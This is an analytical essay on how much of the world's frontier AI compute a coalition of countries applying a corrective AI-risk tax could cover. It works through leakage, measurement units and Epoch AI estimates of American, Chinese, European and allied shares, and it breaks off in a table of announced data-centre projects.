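# How Much of the World's Frontier AI Compute a Taxing Coalition Could Cover

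## Why a tax on AI risk depends on where compute sits

An AI risk tax is meant to make AI developers pay for the expected harm their systems impose on others. It would fall mainly on frontier models, which are about as capable as the best in existence. The harms it targets include AI-assisted bioweapons and a loss of human control over AI systems. Compute, the computing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is a natural thing to tax. But a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a tax in one place may do little more than move the data centre elsewhere. How well the tax works therefore depends on how much of the world's compute is within reach of the taxing coalition, the group of countries that apply the same or a similar tax.

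In current political debate, "compute tax" usually means a different proposal, aimed at automation. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, opposes that tax on the grounds that at most about 8% of jobs face a high risk of automation and that retraining would help workers more. The case for pricing catastrophic risk does not depend on job losses, so this argument does not address it.

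### Why frontier training needs so many chips in so few places

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

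AI chips differ in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Its peak rate is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

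These figures show why nobody trains a frontier model on a few machines. Suppose the chips achieve 30% of their peak rate. A single H100 would then need about 27,000 years to do the arithmetic behind Grok 4, while 100,000 of them would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 100,000) ≈ 8.4 million seconds,

or about 98 days. That fits the general picture in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, where frontier projects require tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

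The chips also have to stay synchronized. Each group processes its own slice of a batch of data, computes how the parameters should change, and exchanges the result with every other group before the next batch begins. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run in which this exchange happens about 1.8 million times, roughly once every five seconds. The model in that run has 72 trillion parameters, whereas an ordinary business internet connection could send the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters in a second. Developers therefore prefer one large campus with very fast internal links, and they have been building larger ones. The largest single site in Epoch AI's records had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, a doubling every seven months.

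Developers could pay to work around this preference, though. Epoch AI calculates that the same hypothetical run could span 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of private fibre, with at most 5% more training time and less than 1% more construction cost. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team had trained a 12-billion-parameter model, small by frontier standards, across four separate American regions over links not much faster than existing ones. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI judges that pooling scattered machines over the public internet is technically feasible but unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. A frontier run therefore still needs large, purpose-built sites, but they need not all be in one jurisdiction.

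### Why compute is a candidate for taxation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) found in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to detect, measure and withhold than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is a physical good, and two developers cannot use the same chip for different jobs at the same time.

The tax would fall on the largest data centres, which are the easiest to detect. One campus that Epoch AI tracks draws about 1.1 gigawatts of power and represents about $35 billion of capital. Epoch AI finds such projects through satellite images and building permits, without any legal power to demand information. A tax office could also demand records, which it would need because nobody can tell from outside a building what its computers are running. Sastry and colleagues note that some data centres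 may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that most also run jobs unrelated to AI.

Most of the measurement needed to tax compute already exists. Cloud companies log usage and bill customers by the GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour). *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to measuring carbon at the smokestack.

The ability to withhold compute matters because somebody must be able to stop a developer who refuses to pay. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access to it, which isn't possible with an algorithm once it is public. Governments could also use control over the chip supply chain to recruit members. A single company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*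 (2025) raises the idea of making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a common regulatory scheme.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing policy proposals for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. This is a serious problem for schemes that require the chip itself to report or refuse work, but probably a smaller one for a tax based on sales records, electricity meters and cloud invoices.

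A deeper worry is that compute is only a proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using it because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, which gives them greater capabilities and more potential for harm, and because developers know how much compute they will use before training starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) counters that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and capability an imperfect guide to risk, so compute is a "very imperfect proxy" that should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. Both can be right, but a tax on compute alone would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one that used the same amount. Even so, a somewhat mistargeted tax does less damage than an equally mistargeted ban, because a developer with a valuable enough project can pay the tax and proceed.

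### A corrective tax in numbers

Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when an activity imposes costs on people outside the transaction. Economists now call such a cost a negative externality and call a tax equal to it a corrective or Pigouvian tax. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) class catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a negative externality because developers capture the gains while society at large and future generations bear the danger.

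Suppose a developer is considering five training runs that would bring in $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. Each costs $30 million, so the developer does the first four. Now suppose each run also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs other people $25 billion, an expected harm of $25 million. The fourth run earns the developer a profit of only $10 million, so the world would be better off without it. A tax of $25 million per run raises the developer's cost to $55 million per run. The developer then drops the fourth run and keeps the other three, whose profits before tax exceed the expected harm. Total benefit net of expected harm rises from $60 million to $75 million.

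If the developer can train abroad, untaxed, for $38 million a run, all four runs are profitable and together earn more than three taxed runs at home. The developer moves abroad, the treasury collects nothing, and the expected harm returns to $100 million, its level before the tax. Because each run now costs $8 million more than it did before the tax, the net benefit falls to $28 million, which is worse than having no tax.

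Relocation undermines a tax on AI risk this much only because the harm crosses borders. If a water tax drives a data centre out of a dry region, the region still gets its water back. But moving a frontier training run elsewhere leaves the danger from the finished model about the same.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and no one has a reliable estimate. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of AI catastrophe "inherently speculative", which makes the right tax rate hard to set. But whatever the right rate is, the relocation problem arises whenever the tax exceeds the cost of moving.

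### What the tax would charge

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and FLOPs among the possible bases for a corrective tax on AI. For a tax on risk, the main candidates are chips, chip-hours and large training runs. With the right rates, all three produce the same bill for a given run. The Grok 4-sized run above uses about 234 million H100-hours, so a charge of 10 cents per H100-hour comes to about $23 million. A charge of $4.7 million per 10²⁶ FLOP gives the same total, as does an annual levy of $876 per H100-equivalent if the developer pays it only for the 98 days of training.

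A levy on chips, by contrast, applies all year. The owner of those 100,000 chips would owe about $88 million annually, whether the chips were training a frontier model, running models for customers or standing idle. But the levy would be easy to administer, because the tax office would only have to count hardware.

A tax on chip-hours would track use more closely, but most of it would still fall on running finished models, which Sastry and colleagues found takes the majority of AI compute. Faivre and Cen warn that if the tax applies only to purchased computing time, large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres. To prevent this, they suggest also taxing internal use at a fixed amount per unit.

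A tax on large training runs would target the risk most directly, and very few companies would pay it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. When the paper appeared in 2025, only a few companies could manage a frontier run, and only once or twice a year. Christoph expects some developers to split their workloads to stay below the threshold. Faivre and Cen consider size thresholds unreliable for the same reason, and they suggest taxing excess profits instead to address the dangers of large models. They concede that such a tax would not price any particular harm. It would also leave the problem of location unsolved, because they expect firms to shift reported profits abroad.

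Any of these charges could also vary with safety. Christoph proposes tradable permits whose cost rises or falls with the results of independent evaluations, and a tax could use the same multiplier. In the example above, a developer who halved the chance of an accident would owe $37.5 million on three runs instead of $75 million, so developers would have a good reason to spend money on safeguards.

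### Leakage and coverage

In their July 2026 survey of AI taxes, Faivre and Cen write that taxing data centres gives firms an incentive to move computation to a state or country with lower rates. Coordinated adoption across jurisdictions would reduce this leakage. They also consider taxing customers' use of AI instead, because customers are harder to relocate, but a tax on the text that models produce for customers largely misses the training stage. They do not say how much computation would move or how many jurisdictions would need to coordinate.

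The leakage rate is the increase in activity that the tax causes outside the coalition, divided by the decrease it causes inside. Suppose the world does 1,000 units of frontier training, 800 of them inside the coalition, and the tax cuts training inside by 100 units and raises it outside by 30. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and world training falls by 70 units. In the earlier example of the departing developer, there were four fewer runs at home and four more abroad, so the leakage rate was 100%.

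Leakage can happen even if no one moves. An untaxed rival may expand because its taxed competitors have raised their prices, or because chips have become easier to buy. Leakage must be measured against what would have happened without the tax, since training outside the coalition may be growing quickly anyway. A low leakage rate can also understate the added risk if the places that gain activity are careless. If a tax cuts training by 100 units inside the coalition but adds 30 units outside, and each outside unit is three times as dangerous, the added training cancels 90% of the reduction in risk.

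Coverage is the share of world frontier compute to which the coalition's tax applies, 80% in this example. It determines how much activity the tax reaches and limits how much can escape. The 200 units of compute outside the coalition would have to grow by 15% to absorb 30 more. If coverage were 50%, there would be 500 units outside, and they would have to grow by only 6%. This difference matters while chips are scarce, and leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

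Whether an AI risk tax can work therefore depends on how much of the world's frontier compute a coalition would cover and how much it must cover to keep leakage small. The share it would cover depends partly on whether the tax follows the chips' location, their owner or the developer using them. These can all point to different countries or companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, a few of which own most of the world's supply. The share it must cover depends on how easily compute can move, and even a high percentage may not be enough. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of varying power. A coalition covering 95% of them would leave about a million outside, ten times the number used in the 98-day run above.

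## Choosing what to count as frontier compute

No government keeps a register of the world's frontier compute, so anyone estimating a coalition's coverage has to choose a measure, and different measures give very different answers. The United States has about 45% of the world's data centres by number of buildings, but about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

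### Chips, computing power, megawatts or buildings

Data centres are easiest to count, because companies advertise them and directories list them. But most do ordinary work such as hosting websites and storing company records, and AI sites vary widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Counting each as one site would give China and the United States equal shares, even though the American site has 93% of their combined computing capacity.

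Counting chips comes closer and would suit a flat tax per chip, but chips also differ a lot in computing power. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's work, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its AI computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. US export controls are part of the reason. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them, and it has only about 15% of the H100's computing power.

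An advantage of measuring compute in megawatts is that a large power supply is hard to hide, and developers often announce new sites by their power capacity. But how much computing a megawatt supports depends on the chip. The table below uses figures from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and includes only the chips' rated power, not cooling or other equipment.

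| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip | Rated power (watts) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 | 370 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 790 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 400 | 880 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 1,430 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 | 2,440 |

A country running 1,000 megawatts of H20s would have about a quarter of the computing power of one running 1,000 megawatts of H100s.

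The H100-equivalent is the best of these units for a tax on training, because the amount of arithmetic largely determines how big a model a developer can train. But it measures only a chip's peak rate of arithmetic and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that theoretical performance does not necessarily match usefulness for large-scale training. The gap can be large when chips run finished models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A tax on running models might therefore need a different unit, which could change countries' shares.

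### Which compute belongs in the total

It is safer to measure coverage with operating chips and use plans only to forecast how coverage might change. Planned sites matter because a tax that takes years to negotiate will apply to future data centres, and large projects often become public long before they open. But plans slip, and countries differ in how much they reveal. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned AI clusters through 2030, its staff left China out because they had too little information on Chinese projects. They also included smaller projects with no completion date in the 2030 total. Ranking countries by planned capacity would therefore favour those with the most public announcements.

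An estimator must also decide how much of the operating stock counts as frontier compute. A strict count would include only sites large enough to host a frontier training run, or part of one. Epoch AI's records of the largest single sites are a natural starting point for this count. A country whose chips are spread across hundreds of small clusters would have little frontier compute by this count, even if its total compute were large.

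Counting only the chips that are training frontier models would understate the capacity a departing developer could use outside the coalition, because developers can change what chips do. A large site that runs chatbots today can train a model next month, and private fibre can link several sites so that they work as one. Counting all AI compute avoids this problem but includes chips too scattered to be much use for a frontier training run. It makes sense to calculate coverage from all AI compute and then from large sites alone. If the two results are close, the choice of count matters little.

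A country's share of world compute also depends on whether chips are assigned by location, which gives its hosting share, or by owner, which gives its ownership share. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, those chips count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user.

The distinction between where a company is headquartered and where it operates comes up throughout the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Switzerland to nine positions in the chain through companies headquartered there and to one through operations on its territory. For Vietnam, the figures are one through headquarters and four through territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

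The right measure depends on what the law taxes. Hosting share fits a tax collected at the data centre, and ownership share fits a tax on companies' worldwide chip holdings. A tax on training runs would fit a count by user, because the developer decides what to train.

Epoch AI has data for each approach. Its *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, while *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates of the compute used by five leading developers. Adding the two together would count a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents twice. The developers' compute also includes what they use for research and for serving customers, so it is larger than their training capacity.

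### How Epoch AI counts, and where the counts err

Most published estimates of national shares go back to Epoch AI, which has used three quite different methods.

**Listing known machines.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses public information to list individual AI supercomputers with their locations and owners, which makes it useful for comparing countries. But it covers only 10–20% of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve treats the list's figures for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

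Low coverage distorts the countries' shares only if the list includes a larger fraction of some countries' compute than of others', which it probably does. Suppose the United States has 75% of world compute, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If the list includes 10% of China's compute and 20% of everyone else's, China's share on the list is 8%, roughly half its true share. The paper acknowledges that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but maintains that this did not affect its coverage.

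**Estimating sales.** A later dataset starts from chip designers' financial accounts, so it includes chips in data centres that nobody has identified. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price to get a number of chips. The prices are the weakest part of the estimate because Nvidia rarely publishes them. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

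Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide an unusually good check on Epoch AI's model. He disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is good accuracy for an outside estimate, though the Blackwell error matters more because each Blackwell chip is considerably more powerful.

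The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google does not disclose how many of its TPU chips it receives, so Epoch AI infers the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what they cost to make. Amazon has disclosed volumes for one of its chips. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei figures.

Epoch AI's error ranges reflect these differences. It estimates that 681,000 H100s and H200s were sold in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Google's TPU v6e, it estimates 40,000 in the first quarter the chip appears, with a range of 16,000 to 72,000. It advises readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally.

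World totals are based on these sales estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, with a combined power demand of over 10 gigawatts. Nvidia had then published results only through October 2025. With sales through the end of 2025, the total is about 20 million.

A sales total overstates the installed stock because some chips have worn out, but the difference is small. Epoch AI's entries for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if owners had scrapped all those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would have been only 8% lower.

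**Following chips through customs.** Sales figures do not reveal which country a chip ends up in. In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer to fill this gap. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, which matters mainly for China. 何 adds that the method takes advantage of the fact that factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them begin their journey in one place. (The same article wrongly places Epoch AI within the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution.)

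In principle, a country keeps the chips it imports and makes, minus those it exports. But chips often travel inside servers, and customs officers record the server rather than the chips in it. The raw figures can look strange. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there.

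Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would place more than $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

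Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the explorer's main results, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, without error ranges. A separate estimate of smuggling provides a rough range for China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled there through 2025. Its median of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, which implies about 1.3 million from other sources. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to that 1.3 million gives a Chinese stock of 1.6 to 2.9 million, or roughly 8% to 15% of the world's 20 million. The true range must be wider, because this calculation accounts only for uncertainty about smuggling. Smuggling also makes the datasets hard to combine, because the estimates described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leave smuggled chips out of China's total.

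Some estimation errors affect shares less than totals. If the estimator undercounts every country by 15%, the shares do not change. An error in a single large country may also have little effect. If the true American stock were 11% bigger than the estimate and every other country's estimate were correct, the US share would rise only from 72% to 74%.

### A ranking with more compute than the world had

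A ranking published on the chart-sharing site Voronoi in 2025 put the United Arab Emirates second in the world in AI compute, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that year. The ranking listed the United States at 39.6 million, nearly half of the world total of around 80 million.

Dividing each country's computing power by its number of chips would have exposed the mistake. The ranking credited the Emirates with about 188,000 chips and the power of 23 million H100s, or more than 120 H100s per chip. Google's TPUv7, one of the most powerful chips of 2025, has the power of 2.3. The figures for Saudi Arabia imply about 130 H100s per chip, and even the American ones imply about seven. Electricity use would also have exposed it. The world total from January 2026 works out at roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, so 23 million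 would need about 15 gigawatts, one and a half times what all the world's AI chips needed.

The ranking most likely added the computing power of planned campuses to that of operating ones. The planned campuses had no chips yet, which would explain the low chip counts. Voronoi's figure for China, 400,000 H100-equivalents from 628,000 chips, is not inflated this way, presumably because so little is public about Chinese plans.

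An error like this would badly distort a coalition estimate. With these figures, the Emirates would hold more than a quarter of the world's compute, so a coalition of every other country would cover only about 71%. China would hold 0.5%, so its membership would hardly seem to matter, and a negotiator who believed the ranking would wrongly put recruiting the Emirates ahead of recruiting China.

### Why shares go stale

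Even a correct share soon goes out of date, because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI's entries from the start of 2022 to September 2024 add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents. The total reached about 20 million at the end of 2025, so about three-quarters of that stock was less than 15 months old.

Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT but is still very fast. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year measured growth in the total stock since 2022, including the 2023 surge. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest chips, Rubin, in the quarter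 that ended in July 2026.

If additions grow 2.5-fold every year, each year's additions are 2.5 times the previous year's, 6.25 times those of the year before that, and so on. The total stock then also grows 2.5-fold a year. The chips that existed a year ago make up 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of today's stock, and the past year's additions make up the other 60%. So for any country,

share in a year = 0.4 × share today + 0.6 × share of the coming year's additions.

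A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would include about 12 million from that year. Sales in 2026 would add about 30 million, for a total of about 50 million.

If each year's new chips make up 60% of the stock at year's end, a country that has 10% of the stock but starts to receive 20% of new chips will have 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16% after one year and over 18% after two. A coalition agreement based on the original 10% would be badly out of date before most legislatures could pass it. The shift is smaller for a country whose share of new chips is close to its share of the stock. The United States reportedly received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, and if that continues, its share of the stock will rise from 72% to about 76% within a year.

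The same growth makes it risky to combine figures with different dates. A new site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 but only 1% of the projected stock a year later. Dividing the capacity of a site that opens in late 2026 by the 2025 total would therefore overstate what the site adds to the host country's share by a factor of two and a half.

Delays between sale and operation matter for the same reason. If data centres take three months to install new chips, the chips running today are those sold at least three months ago. At the current growth rate, that is only about 80% of the chips sold so far. The countries expanding fastest will have the largest proportion of their chips waiting to be installed, so sales figures will slightly overstate their share of operating chips.

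Because recent additions soon make up most of the stock, an estimator might prefer to count only them. They show earlier when compute starts to move, but they are erratic over short periods. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, partly because it switched to more powerful chips. One such delivery can sharply change a country's share of a quarter's additions even if where developers build hasn't lastingly changed. Counting a full year of additions smooths out most of these swings, and a year's additions already make up more than half of the stock.

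## Counting the United States and its allies

The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and the two main estimates of its share differ by only a few percentage points. Its allies' share is much less certain. Countries other than the United States and China have a combined 10% of the world's compute by one method and 18% by another, and the allies have only part of that.

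### The American share by three methods

| Method | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records and Chinese production | 2022 to about mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| List of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| List of large data centres | June 2026 | 93% | 2% | 5% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, published in October 2026. The second comes from Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips). The third adds up the 39 operating sites in Epoch AI's records of large data centres in early June 2026.

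The first two American figures look close, but they describe different dates. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its share of the stock must have been below 72% before that. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips added in the latest six months make up about 37% of it, and

0.63 × share at the end of 2025 + 0.37 × 78% = 72%,

which gives about 68% for the end of 2025. 何 cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for that date. The two approaches therefore disagree by about seven points, not three.

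Most of the difference between the estimates probably comes from small clusters. The cluster list over-represents machines big enough to attract attention, which are mostly American. Customs records also include the few hundred chips that a European bank or a Japanese university buys. That would explain why the share of "everyone else" is nearly twice as large in the customs estimate. Part of the difference could also be real change after May 2025, since most of the world's AI chips are newer than that.

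The third method gives the United States a far larger share because it counts only the largest sites. Of the 39 sites, 35 were in the United States and one each was in China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) sets a threshold of roughly 100 megawatts at full size, and a lower one outside the United States to balance the coverage, but describes its list as still incomplete. The 93% American share is therefore probably too high. But the Chinese sites with recent entries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* have only 48,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents each, so adding a handful of them would lower the American share by only a few percentage points.

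The 72% and the 93% can both be roughly right. The 39 sites had about a quarter of the world's compute. If the United States had 93% of that quarter and 72% of the total, it had

(72% − 0.25 × 93%) ÷ 0.75 = 65%

of the compute everywhere else. A tax that applied only to very large data centres would thus find more of its base in the United States than a tax on all AI chips would. For all AI compute, 72% is the best single figure because customs records have the broadest coverage, and anything from 68% to 78% is plausible.

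### The largest American sites

The world's five largest data centres by computing power are all in the United States. This count uses Epoch AI's definition, which treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and have the same operator or hardware owner. The table gives the five data centres' capacity in late 2026 and their users as of June.

| Site | State | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) |
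|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Turning these capacities into shares requires a world total. At the growth rate used above, the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have reached about 43 million by early November 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the compute in use worldwide, which implies a total of 44 million by then. A working figure of 45 million for November is reasonable, though it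 is about a fifth too low if Liang's numbers are right. With a total of 45 million, Colossus 2 has 3.3% of the world's AI compute and the five sites together have about 11%.

Any of the five could train a frontier model. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier for Grok 4, Colossus 2 could do all the arithmetic used to train Grok 4 in about one week with 8-bit operations, or about two weeks with 16-bit operations. In practice, its users divide it among several jobs, including serving customers. One user, Cursor, sells an AI coding tool.

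New Carlisle has more power than Stargate Abilene but about 20% less computing capacity, probably because it runs Amazon's own Trainium chips while Abilene runs Nvidia's recent B300s. A tax on megawatts would therefore charge Anthropic more for New Carlisle than OpenAI for Abilene, even though New Carlisle has less computing capacity.

The order of the smaller sites is unreliable. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Prometheus could easily be larger than New Carlisle. The ranking also changes quickly. Prometheus was the largest site in the world in late May. Between 28 October and 1 November, Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, partly because it revised an old entry and partly because more chips had come online. That increase equals about 1% of the world's compute.

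### What Europe hosts

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025. Its authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that democracies should build more AI infrastructure together. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share of compute at 5%, compared with about 25% of world GDP.

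Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found that, as of June 2026, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to have less computing power than a single American site, New Carlisle. That site then had about 686,000 H100-equivalents, or around 2% of the world's AI compute.

If Europe's total share is nearly 5%, more than half of its compute must be in small clusters or unreported sites. This is quite plausible, because European universities, cloud companies and manufacturers all buy AI chips in modest numbers. Europe would then contribute a smaller share of a coalition's frontier compute than of its total compute, because a developer could not easily train a frontier model on a thousand small clusters.

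The comparison covers only large, publicly known sites, so a few large unannounced ones could reverse its result. But such a site would be hard to hide, because even one a tenth the size of New Carlisle needs a grid connection and permits.

The only operating site in the European Union among the 39 was the Start Campus at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. It had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, less than a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. According to Epoch AI, Nscale, a British company, owns the chips, and Microsoft uses them.

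### The other allies

Epoch AI's headline customs results give shares only for the United States and China. The ranges below come from known sites and from the compute that remains after subtracting the other estimates. The AI Chip Imports explorer's figures for other countries, wherever it has them, would be a better basis for negotiating a real agreement.

Customs records leave 18% of the world total for all countries other than the United States and China. The two large sites in Malaysia and Indonesia accounted for about 1% of the world total in mid-2026. Subtracting them leaves at most 17% for the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia combined. Their actual share must be lower, because the Gulf states, India, Singapore and many other countries also have AI chips.

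The cluster list gives a lower figure. It leaves only 10% of the world's compute for everyone else, so the allies would have 5% if they held half of that. A central estimate of about 10% for the allies seems reasonable, with 4% in the European Union and 6% in the other seven countries. This estimate is a judgement and could be several percentage points too high or too low.

Splitting the 6% among the seven is harder still. None had an operating site among the 39 in June 2026, but a country can have a fair amount of compute without having one of those sites. A 100-megawatt site with chips as efficient as Abilene's would have about 124,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.3–0.4% of the world total at the time. Three sites just under that size would give a country about 1%. An average of slightly under 1% each fits the evidence, but it would be hard to rule out 2% or 3% for one or two of them.

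South Korea and Australia are probably near the bottom of the range. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list both, along with Italy, as allies with no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips. Japan has a long record in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI groups it with Germany and France as former leaders that now play marginal roles. Large technology companies, most of them American, have replaced governments and universities as the main builders of large supercomputers. The United Kingdom, Norway and Canada could be anywhere in the range.

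Taiwan's factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so a customs-based estimate of its own stock subtracts the chips it exports from the chips it produces, two very large and nearly equal numbers. A 1% error in recorded exports would move Taiwan's estimated share by about one percentage point, which may be as large as the share itself. Even a published customs figure would therefore need confirmation from known sites.

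Taiwan also shows that hosting share is a poor measure of an ally's importance to a coalition. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can hold, from raw materials to finished services, and only a few of them involve hosting compute. Without Taiwan or the Netherlands, a coalition would cover almost as much compute but lose most of its influence over who can buy new chips.

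India may not belong in this group. It has no defence treaty with the United States, and it might prefer to stay outside a coalition and attract the developers that the tax drives away. Including India hardly changes the count for now, because it had no operating site among the 39 in June 2026 and its share is probably below 2%. Its inclusion could matter more later, since Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies, plans a one-gigawatt site in Gujarat.

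### Announced projects and built ones

Allied countries appear to have much more compute if announced projects are counted. The table lists the largest allied and Indian projects in Epoch AI's cluster list, along with the planned expansion at Sines.

| Project | Country | Planned H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-gigawatt cluster | South Korea | 5,100,000 | 2028 |
| Fluidstack campus | France | 1,300,000 | 2028 |
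| Reliance, Jamnagar | India | 1,100,000 | 2027 |
| Three Sesterce sites | France | 1,060,000 | 2028 |
| Start Campus, Sines | Portugal | 470,000 | 2027 |

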